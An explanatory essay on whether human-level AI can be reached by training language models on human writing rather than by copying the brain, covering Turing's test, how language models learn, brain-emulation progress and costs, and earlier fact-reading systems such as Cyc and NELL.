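# Can a machine reach human-level AI by reading text instead of copying the brain?

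## What is the shortcut, and what would it skip?

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. The human brain is the only thing known to do all of this, so one long-standing plan was to start from the brain, either by scanning one and running the copy on a computer or by studying brains until their principles were clear enough to program. Both approaches depend on progress in neuroscience.

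The shortcut is to build a program that learns from human writing instead of copying the brain. People have written down much of what they know and how they reason, so a program that captured the patterns in that writing well enough might converse like a person. Its builders would not have to know how a neuron works. The usual measure of success is the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a human through a text conversation.

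### The argument

The case for the shortcut has four premises. Any of them could be false while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Conversation can probe almost any intellectual ability. | Have text-trained systems passed the Turing test, and what does a pass show? |
| 2. Human writing records much of what conversation draws on. | Why would learning to predict text teach a machine about the world? What had to be added to reading, and what is still missing? |
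| 3. A method that handles nested symbolic structure, and models enough writing, could therefore converse like a person. | Can a text predictor handle hierarchical, symbolic thinking? |
| 4. Nothing in this requires knowing how neurons work. | Did text-trained systems really do without the brain's mechanisms? |

A long-standing objection to the claim about writing comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human learning is mainly tacit. *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks* (2023) cites him against the idea that language is the best measure of thought. His objection applies to both testing a machine and training it, since a skill that nobody can put into words will not show up in an interview or in a library. A partial reply is that the shortcut needs only what conversation draws on, and a person can talk sensibly about cycling without being able to ride. But success would then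 mean less, because the machine would only have to talk about cycling too.

Nested structure, in the third premise, means parts inside parts. In "the dog that the neighbours bought barks", the dog does the barking, although "neighbours" is closer to the verb. Plans nest in the same way, with small errands inside larger ones. As recently as 2017, this looked like the weak point. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a survey published that year of attempts to join neural networks to formal logic, placed the symbolic knowledge that human-level AI needs far outside the reach of the neural networks of its day. It also observed that people handle symbols well using brains, which are networks of neurons. Its criticism was therefore about the artificial networks then in use, and it left open whether some other network could handle symbolic knowledge.

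### Turing's game

The idea that conversation can stand in for thought goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and at once set it aside. To answer it he would have had to define "machine" and "think", and if the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He wanted a replacement that was close to the original question and less ambiguous. (Turing had already sketched a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier paper, *Intelligent Machinery*.)

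The replacement is a parlour game for three. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator puts typed questions to both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time, and both claim to be the human.

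Typing matters because it separates intellectual from physical ability. Turing saw no sense in penalising a machine for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast of their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Typed questions can still cover a wide range of subjects. Turing's examples ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, and he thought the method suited "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". This breadth is the first premise of the shortcut. It holds because the judge chooses the topic and can follow up on any answer, so a machine with a fixed stock of replies would soon run out of them. How much a particular test probes depends on who asks the questions and for how long. Turing's forecast for the game assumed an average interrogator and five minutes of questions.

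The paper also makes an early argument that nobody needs to know how neurons work. People thought it important that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, was entirely mechanical, so electricity could not be essential. He thought anyone looking for similarities between the two should look for "mathematical analogies of function". He was also willing to accept machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

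Turing gives the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, unlike a digital computer. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will answer when asked for the value of π. But it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others lower probabilities. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart, though they have almost nothing in common inside. Current language models produce text in a broadly similar way, by choosing among possible continuations according to their probabilities.

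### The child machine

Turing's next problem was how to get the necessary knowledge into a computer. He guessed that playing the game well, at least against a blind man, would take no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about half of what he said the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held. He was more worried about the programming. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, it would take some sixty people fifty years, even if they threw nothing away.

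Turing proposed building a child's mind and educating it. An adult mind, he reasoned, comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. If a newborn's mind is like a notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, a programmer might be able to build the mechanism and let a teacher fill the sheets. The experimenter would build one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, except that the experimenter would use intelligence to choose the changes.

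Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) likens this to reinforcement learning, the modern method of training a system on reward signals. Turing recognized that if a pupil has no other channel, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined how sore a child would be after learning a poem by guesswork, with a blow for every wrong guess. Most of the content therefore had to come through language. He thought the machine could do without eyes and legs, citing Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

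The shortcut keeps much of Turing's plan: a simple mechanism, a large body of content supplied mostly as language, and a teacher who may have little idea what is going on inside the pupil. It skips the two-way lessons, in which the teacher responds to the pupil, and relies instead on text that people wrote for other people. Turing used the *Britannica* only as a measure of storage and did not suggest having the machine read it. He also thought it worth trying a quite different approach, which was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing things out and naming them.

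The idea of teaching a machine as if in a classroom lasted a long time. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) set out a plan to train a machine first with an artificial teacher in a simulated environment and then with human users. The plan was meant to avoid scripting every situation by hand, which the text route also avoids, but it still relied on lessons.

### Copying, borrowing and reading

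*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing described the main problem as how to programme a machine "to imitate a brain". Imitating a brain could mean several quite different projects.

The most literal way to copy the brain is emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would. Armstrong and Sotala, who sort predictions about AI into types, use it as their example of a plan, in which someone scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer. Emulation has its own shortcut. A faithful enough copy would include the structure that does the thinking, so nobody would need a theory of how thinking works. But making the copy would require very detailed knowledge of the brain's parts.

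A less demanding approach than copying the brain is to take a principle from neuroscience, such as the short pulses nerve cells use to signal, and use it in a machine that is otherwise nothing like a brain. Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech, expected most exchange between neuroscience and AI to take this form. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), he thought it unlikely that AI researchers would wait for a good understanding of the brain and then import it whole. He was hopeful about future borrowing, but he struggled to name past cases in which AI had taken its higher-level ideas from neuroscience.

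Others wanted to follow the brain much more closely. In *Developing AI with Simulated Neurons*, Huyck (2012) restated his earlier view that following the human model was the best way to reach general AI that passes the Turing test, because people are the only truly intelligent system known. He accepted that this meant understanding psychology, neural processing and neural learning. In *Developing Artificial Intelligence by Modelling the Brain*, he added that a brain-like system could overcome two persistent weaknesses of AI, its confinement to single subjects and its lack of grounding, which is the connection between words and the things they refer to.

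The remaining route is learning from what people have written, which was easy to overlook for a long time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists two routes: developing intelligent algorithms by hand and replicating a human brain in great detail. A system trained on text fits neither description well. People write the learning procedure by hand, but not the rules the finished system uses to hold a conversation.

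The usual answer to Huyck is an analogy with flight, which *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks* takes from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Engineers built working aircraft without perfectly imitating birds, and AI likewise need not perfectly imitate human thought to succeed. This is a fair reply to the claim that imitation is necessary, but it gives no reason to expect that text will be enough, since many early attempts at flight also ignored birds and failed.

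Borrowing from the brain and learning from text also overlap, because the artificial neural networks that learn from text were first inspired by biology. Their resemblance to real nervous systems is disputable. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine for *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

### How a language model works

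The systems that now follow the text route are language models, programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of text given what came before. For example, after "The kettle was cold, so she switched it", a language model would probably give "on" a high probability.

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units the model works with. A token is usually a word or part of one. "Cold" is probably a single token, while a rarer word might become two. Given the text up to "switched it", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most of the probability might go to "on", a little to "off" and almost none to "Tuesday".

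A model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage. The training program runs the model over a very large collection of human writing. At each position, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because each one is the next token in the text.

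To give "on" a higher probability than "off", the model has to use "cold", which appears several words earlier. The transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, makes that easy. Each position can draw information directly from earlier ones, and training determines how much weight each earlier position gets. A transformer repeats this process in many layers, so later layers can work on combinations that earlier layers formed. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

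Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. If a user asks it why the woman switched the kettle on, it may well add three more comprehension questions, as a school workbook would. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or problem solver by training it further on example answers, human ratings or checked solutions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) summarises the whole process as learning from "distributional statistics and reinforcement learning feedback", meaning first from which words occur together and then from rewards. Language provides most of the content and rewards shape what the machine does with it, a division that Turing would have found familiar.

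### Passing the test is a smaller claim than human-level AI

The four premises lead to a machine that converses like a person, but reaching human-level AI requires the further assumption that anything that can talk like a person about any kind of work could also do that work. This assumption is easy to make without noticing because AI researchers have often defined their goal by behaviour. The 1955 proposal that named the field, which Rapaport quotes, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human.

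In Turing's sample dialogue, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right sum instantly would be better at arithmetic but worse at imitating a person. Turing accepted the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose the game, because it thought differently from a person. But he argued that the objection wouldn't matter if a machine could play well.

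That other direction matters more now, because Jones and Bergen report that three language models have passed the Turing test. They suggest that the test measures how human a player seems, and that intelligence is only one part of that. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also summarises a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that lists the Turing test and human-level performance on cognitive tasks as separate definitions of AGI.

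The Decoder's *DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes a much harder test that Legg has proposed. A system would first have to pass all typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people would then search for weak points for months, with access to every detail of how it works. What Legg calls full AGI would also include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Even if all four premises of the shortcut are true, a machine could win Turing's game against an average judge in five minutes and still fail Legg's test.

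## How far has copying the brain got?

The case for copying the brain is that the brain already works, so a faithful enough copy should work too. Someone who designs an intelligent machine from scratch has no assurance that the design can work.

Huyck, who thought that following the human model was the best way to pass the Turing test, was reacting to the narrowness of the programs of his day. A judge might bring up football, house plants or the player's family, and those programs coped with one subject at a time. Systems built on logic needed a fresh body of knowledge for each subject. Artificial neural networks learned from data, but each one learned a single small task. Huyck wanted "one network that solves a host of problems", as the brain does. (His complaint about narrow networks has dated, since a single language model can now discuss all three subjects.)

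But he thought a literal copy, made by simulating large numbers of neurons and wiring them together as anatomy suggests, "probably would not work". A mistake in the model of the neuron or in the wiring could ruin the simulation, and nobody had a good theory of how neurons combine into working brain areas. He preferred to start with something like a simulated frog that could tell a crane from a fly, and build up from there.

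Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, were more hopeful about copying the brain without understanding it. They argued that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If the brain ties ideas together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, for example, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if the programmers had no idea that it mattered. They accepted that researchers would need some theory to know which data to collect and how to test the result. But they thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers couldn't clearly measure how far they were from theirs.

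### Emulation and simulation

The roadmap distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A brain moves to its next state by a rule that depends on its current state and its input, and its output depends on its current state. Another system simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if it also changes state by the same rule, allowing for a relabelling of the states. The Turing test is based only on outputs, so a system that simulates a brain without emulating it could pass.

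*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to specify its writer's brain. This is a strong objection to using text to copy a particular person, but it matters much less for human-level AI, which does not need anyone's childhood memories.

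### From tissue to a running model

Mapping a brain destroys it, so researchers first record the activity of the animal's neurons while it is alive, using either electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active. After the animal dies, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The sections must be this thin because the brain's finest fibres are 50 nanometres across or less.

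Software then follows each neuron from one image to the next and assembles the pieces in three dimensions. It sometimes breaks a neuron into fragments or merges two into one, so people check the results by eye. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, proofreading the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours.

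The next job is to work out what each connection does. Neurons mostly communicate at synapses, small junctions where one cell releases a chemical that affects another. An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but reveals very little about their chemistry, which determines how strong they are and whether they excite or inhibit the receiving cell. Modellers try to estimate these properties by adjusting them until the model's activity resembles recordings from the living animal.

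In the finished model, each neuron is a set of equations that a computer recalculates many times a second. The simplest model neurons add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold. More complex ones track electrical currents through the cell's membrane. Researchers can check the model by testing whether it predicts recordings they didn't use to fit it. They can also connect it to a simulated body and compare the body's behaviour with the animal's.

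### How much detail a copy needs

Someone emulating an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and ignores the exact currents in its chips, because the logic does not depend on them. Brain emulation relies on the brain having a similar level, below which detail can be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if there were no such level. They listed eleven candidate levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions, and for most of them estimated what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time.

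| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons and the state of their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | The above, plus currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
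| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected brain emulation to require a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two thought that the first emulations might have to model the states or positions of protein complexes, at level 8 or 9. Moving from level 4 to level 5 increases the memory needed by a quarter and the processing needed by a factor of ten thousand. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, full human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century.

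They thought a lack of computing power, or of money for large scanning facilities, was most likely to hold the field back. Computing power has been less of a problem than they feared. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But as Schons explains, the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has. The run showed that computers can handle as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but it gave very little evidence about whether those neurons were doing what a brain does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the research by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a shortage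 of good experimental data as the main barrier.

### The worm that nobody has emulated

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away. The obvious candidate was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. White and colleagues had published its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images and combined sections from several worms. Other groups have since mapped around ten individual worms.

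Nobody has yet used these maps to build a convincing simulation of a worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it does not yet follow chemical trails, seek a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. For a long time, the model's neurons sent signals to the body but received none back, so the simulated worm could not sense its own movements. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, responds to simple sensory signals and reproduces the zigzag path of a real worm.

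Copying the worm's brain is hard partly because researchers have never recorded all 300 of its neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of them and last only minutes. A crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of which neuron is which. OpenWorm's modellers also lacked measurements for most of the channels that carry current in the worm's cells, so they used values from other species.

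Even a perfect wiring map would not have been enough to predict the worm's behaviour. For each connection, a modeller still has to find out how strongly one neuron affects the other and whether the effect changes with use. Recordings of neural activity help, but many different model settings can fit the same recording. For example, two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. Researchers can tell these cases apart by switching on one neuron and watching the rest.

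Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring map predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and affect cells with no direct connection to them. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, which are just one type of these chemicals. This mismatch between signals and wiring is the most damaging result so far for anyone hoping to simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, because researchers know the worm's wiring better than any other animal's.

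Simeon and colleagues modelled the worm differently, using a method that partly resembles the text route. They pooled recordings of neural activity from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict the next step from the previous ones. The networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead, but they include no model of how the cells work, so by the roadmap's definition this is simulation. They also produce only neural activity, not a body or behaviour.

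### From flies to people

Larger animals give a clearer idea of how far the mapping still has to go.

| Animal | Neurons | Finest wiring map so far | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Single brain regions |
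| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Full neuron count, with guessed wiring |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Copying has made the most progress with the fly. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration completed the wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from it. The group fed simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons and let activity spread through the connections. The neurons that became active and their firing rates were reasonably close to those in real flies. This is good evidence that a connectome can predict something about an animal that the modellers did not put in by hand. But the model covered only a small part of what a fly does. As Schons points out, most of the model brain stayed silent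 so as not to interfere with feeding, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate.

Researchers have so far mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The MICrONS consortium's 2025 map covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse brain by volume. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 that people have fully proofread.

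### Did anyone upload a fly?

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", in a post quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The simulated brain had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It was largely the Berkeley group's model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, had become a senior scientist at Eon. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation. Eon added the connection between the brain and an existing simulation of a fly's body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released the code for the brain but not for this connection.

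The weak point was the connection between the brain model and the simulated body. FlyWire mapped the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which, like a spinal cord, connects the brain to the muscles. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the model could control a body without a nerve cord, and that some accused Eon of misleading the public. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, conceded in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. His team knew which brain activity goes with which movements, so they linked that activity to the simulated body themselves instead of copying the link from the fly's anatomy.

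*The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, illustrates the objection with a deliberately absurd model in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body. After training with rewards, the simulated animal also moved in a convincingly lifelike way. If the wrong animal's brain can produce a similar performance, a video of lifelike movement is very weak evidence that anyone has copied the right one, though the fly's wiring may still have contributed to the movement in Eon's model. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

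A newer map removes one of Eon's difficulties. This connectome of an adult male fly covers both the brain and the nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. Its release in 2026 set off another round of videos, in which virtual flies played the shooting game Doom, traded cryptocurrency and sliced blocks in the music game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how several of these worked and found that most did not run the full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and could not play others. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

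Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for calling a brain model an emulation. Besides an accurate connectome, the model needs diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and interacting systems of chemical signals. No existing model of any animal meets this standard.

### What a mouse or a human would cost

In 2025 dollars, the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse connectome to cost around a billion dollars, and to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost the same.

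In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons thought brain emulation was absurd when he read this, but has since changed his mind because of three inventions. The first is a polymer that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can make out the synapses. The second is a set of protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, making it much easier to trace. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. His estimates, which he calls optimistic, are as follows.

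| Project | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an animal with under a million neurons | About $100 million | In three to eight years |
| First mouse connectome | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | About five years of work |
| First mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human connectome | About $100 billion at today's equipment prices | No date given |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

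Schons says that the mouse and human emulations could easily cost ten times more, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which at the latest would be close to 2100. Both forecasts also assume that somebody first succeeds with a small animal. The human emulation is forecast to cost less than the connectome it presumably needs, which makes sense only if prices keep falling. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar but vaguer estimate of a few decades. This estimate is hardly independent, because one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report.

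Eon's timetable is much shorter. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A US National Institutes of Health project launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Mapping the brain is also easier than recording its activity. Researchers can image preserved tissue for as long as they like, but they have to record activity in a living animal. The largest recordings in mice sample about a million neurons roughly 20 times a second. Schons thinks a complete recording would need to sample all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, and he does not expect this to become feasible in the near term. Researchers would instead have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, using rules worked out in flies and fish. In one attempt to gather the necessary data, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish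 and then scanned the same fish's brain. The work has cost over $10 million since 2019, and the proofreading was still going on when Schons wrote.

Progress has been slow partly because so few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are pursuing it directly. More money would help, and so might better AI, which has already transformed the tracing of neurons. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much, because much of the work is handling tissue, and the chemical reactions involved can't be hurried.

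He also expects the first human model to be generic, since it would combine data from many people instead of copying one brain. That would be good enough for human-level AI. It would fit the roadmap's category of "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a person can. Passing for a specific individual is a separate, later goal in the roadmap, with a personalised Turing test judged by people who know the original.

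## What did earlier programs that read the web achieve?

Long before today's language models, researchers tried to get human knowledge into computers through language. They represented this knowledge with explicit symbols, as facts and rules that people can read and a program can reason with. Their programs collected millions of facts, and one won a television quiz, but none could hold a conversation with a judge who was free to change the subject.

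### Writing common sense by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. He thought a program could not learn much by reading until it had the common sense that writers take for granted, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. He planned to have his staff write this common sense by hand, in formal logic, until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading.

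Cyc can draw conclusions that nobody typed in. In an example from Nautilus' *A.I. Has Grown Up and Left Home*, it infers that the author of *Ulysses* was no more than eight feet tall, because James Joyce wrote the book, Joyce was human and humans grow to at most eight feet. But nearly all such rules have exceptions. Robert Wadlow, an American who died in 1940, was almost nine feet tall. "Cats have four legs" needs a further rule for injured cats and another for mutants, so the work of writing rules grew rapidly.

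After more than 25 years, Cyc held 5 million assertions. Lenat had said that it would need 100 million to reason like a person, and at that pace the rest would take about 475 more years. Reading was supposed to speed this up, but *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) still describes Cyc's knowledge as hand-crafted after four decades. Cyc is also a closed system, so outsiders can't easily judge how good its common sense is. Lenat announced in 2003 that Cyc had predicted the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists six months ahead, but as Nautilus points out, Cyc had also raised the possibility that Al Qaeda would use trained dolphins to bomb the Hoover Dam.

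### Taking facts from web pages

Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington used programs to extract facts from web pages instead of writing the facts by hand. Earlier extraction programs looked for a few relations chosen in advance, such as which company makes which product, and people had to write rules or label examples for each new relation. Banko, Cafarella and colleagues pointed out in *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (2007) that this labour grows in proportion to the number of relations. They proposed open information extraction, in which the program takes the relation from the words of each sentence.

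The group's system, TextRunner, turned sentences into triples such as (Edison; invented; light bulbs). It labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech and picked out pairs of noun phrases that were close together. A classifier then decided whether the text expressed a trustworthy relation between them. Analysing the full grammar of every sentence on the web would have taken too much computation, so the group did this for only some sentences, used simple rules to mark good and bad extractions, and trained the faster classifier on the results.

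Yates, Banko and colleagues (2007) ran the TextRunner system on 9 million web pages. It processed 133 million sentences in under 68 hours of processor time and produced 7.8 million triples. Human reviewers judged 80.4% of a sample of 400 triples to be correct, which suggests that about 1.5 million in the full set were wrong. Among TextRunner's 11 million most probable triples, Banko and colleagues counted over a million concrete facts and over 6.5 million abstract assertions.

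Programs could still do useful things with such material. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) describes one that answered the question "Which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis?" by combining the statement that kale is high in calcium with the statement that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis.

### What a triple leaves out

Triples suit simple facts, but people often write about what somebody believes, wants or denies. The table shows what an ideal extractor of each kind would store for the sentence "Ann thinks Bob sold the car he borrowed", assuming it knew that "he" was Bob.

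| Format | What the program stores | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat triples | (Bob; sold; the car) and (Bob; borrowed; the car) | Ann, the fact that the sale is only her belief, and whether both triples concern the same car |
| Triples with an attribution field | (Bob; sold; the car), attributed to Ann, thinks; and (Bob; borrowed; the car) | Whether both triples concern the same car, and whether Ann knows about the borrowing |
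| Nested triples | T1 (Bob; sold; the car), T2 (Bob; borrowed; the car), T3 (Ann; thinks; T1) | The same, unless the program also gives the car its own label and links T2 to Ann |

Flat triples record Ann's opinion about the sale as a fact, and real extractors made this mistake. *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* (Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "Early astronomers believed that the earth is the center of the universe", which two earlier systems turned into a plain statement about the earth. The paper's system, OLLIE, added a field for who holds the belief. This corrected 55% of the extractions that had the field and introduced an error in 3%.

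*MinIE*, by Gashteovski, Gemulla and del Corro, gives the example of a sentence in which the Joker believes that Batman was not born in Gotham City. Their system stores the triple (Batman; was born in; Gotham City), with labels marking it as negated and as the Joker's view. Such labels are easy to lose, and a program that ignored them would record that Batman was born in Gotham City.

An attribution field also holds only one layer. To record that Carol doubts that Ann thinks Bob sold the car, a program needs triples that can contain other triples. *Nested Propositions in Open Information Extraction* (Bhutani, Jagadish and Radev, 2016) describes such a system, called NestIE. On 200 news sentences, its output scored 2.8 out of 5 for informativeness, against 2.1 for OLLIE. It produced more correct triples than OLLIE, 469 against 359, but a smaller share of its triples were correct, 51% against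 68%. Symbols could represent nesting, but extracting it from ordinary sentences was much harder.

Even nested triples leave out that the car was probably not Bob's to sell, which most readers would notice at once. A program can infer this only if it knows that borrowing a thing does not make it yours and that people normally sell what they own. Cyc's staff wrote rules like these because people rarely state them.

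### The program that never stopped reading

In January 2010, Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program meant to read the web around the clock and use what it learned to read better the next day. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run of 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Its builders supplied 10 to 15 examples of each.

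Four components of NELL proposed new facts. One looked for telling phrases, such as "mayor of X". Another found lists and tables on web pages that contained known examples, and proposed the other entries as new ones. A third used the form of the words. For example, a name ending in "ism" might be an art movement. The last found rules, such as that an athlete in the NBA almost certainly plays basketball. A person approved these rules before NELL used them.

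The two components that used phrases and lists gave each candidate a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted patterns that had found it. NELL promoted a candidate to a "belief" if a single component gave it a probability above 0.9. For these two components, that took at least four patterns, since three gave 0.875 and four gave about 0.94. NELL also promoted less certain candidates that more than one component had proposed. Candidates had to fit the category system, so a known city could not also become an athlete. NELL never removed a belief once it had promoted it.

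By the end of the run, NELL had 242,453 beliefs, 95% of which only put something in a category. Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% of the beliefs were correct, but accuracy fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Each estimate comes from a sample of only 100 beliefs and could be off by up to about ten points, which is too little to explain the fall.

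NELL learned the easiest facts first, and its mistakes also led to further mistakes. For example, it had correctly listed cookies as baked goods. Web pages also mention cookies that "are enabled in" a browser, so NELL adopted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for finding baked goods. The pattern turned up "persistent cookies". The component that classified phrases by their word forms had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" were baked goods, so it classified this one the same way, and NELL accepted the mistake as fact.

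Later versions of NELL could delete beliefs, and members of the public helped correct its mistakes. By July 2017, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.8 million of them were high-confidence. Tests of versions up to November 2016 found that its reading had become more accurate. But it was running out of easy material. For example, it had already found common emotions such as gladness and loneliness, and was now listing "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness" as emotions.

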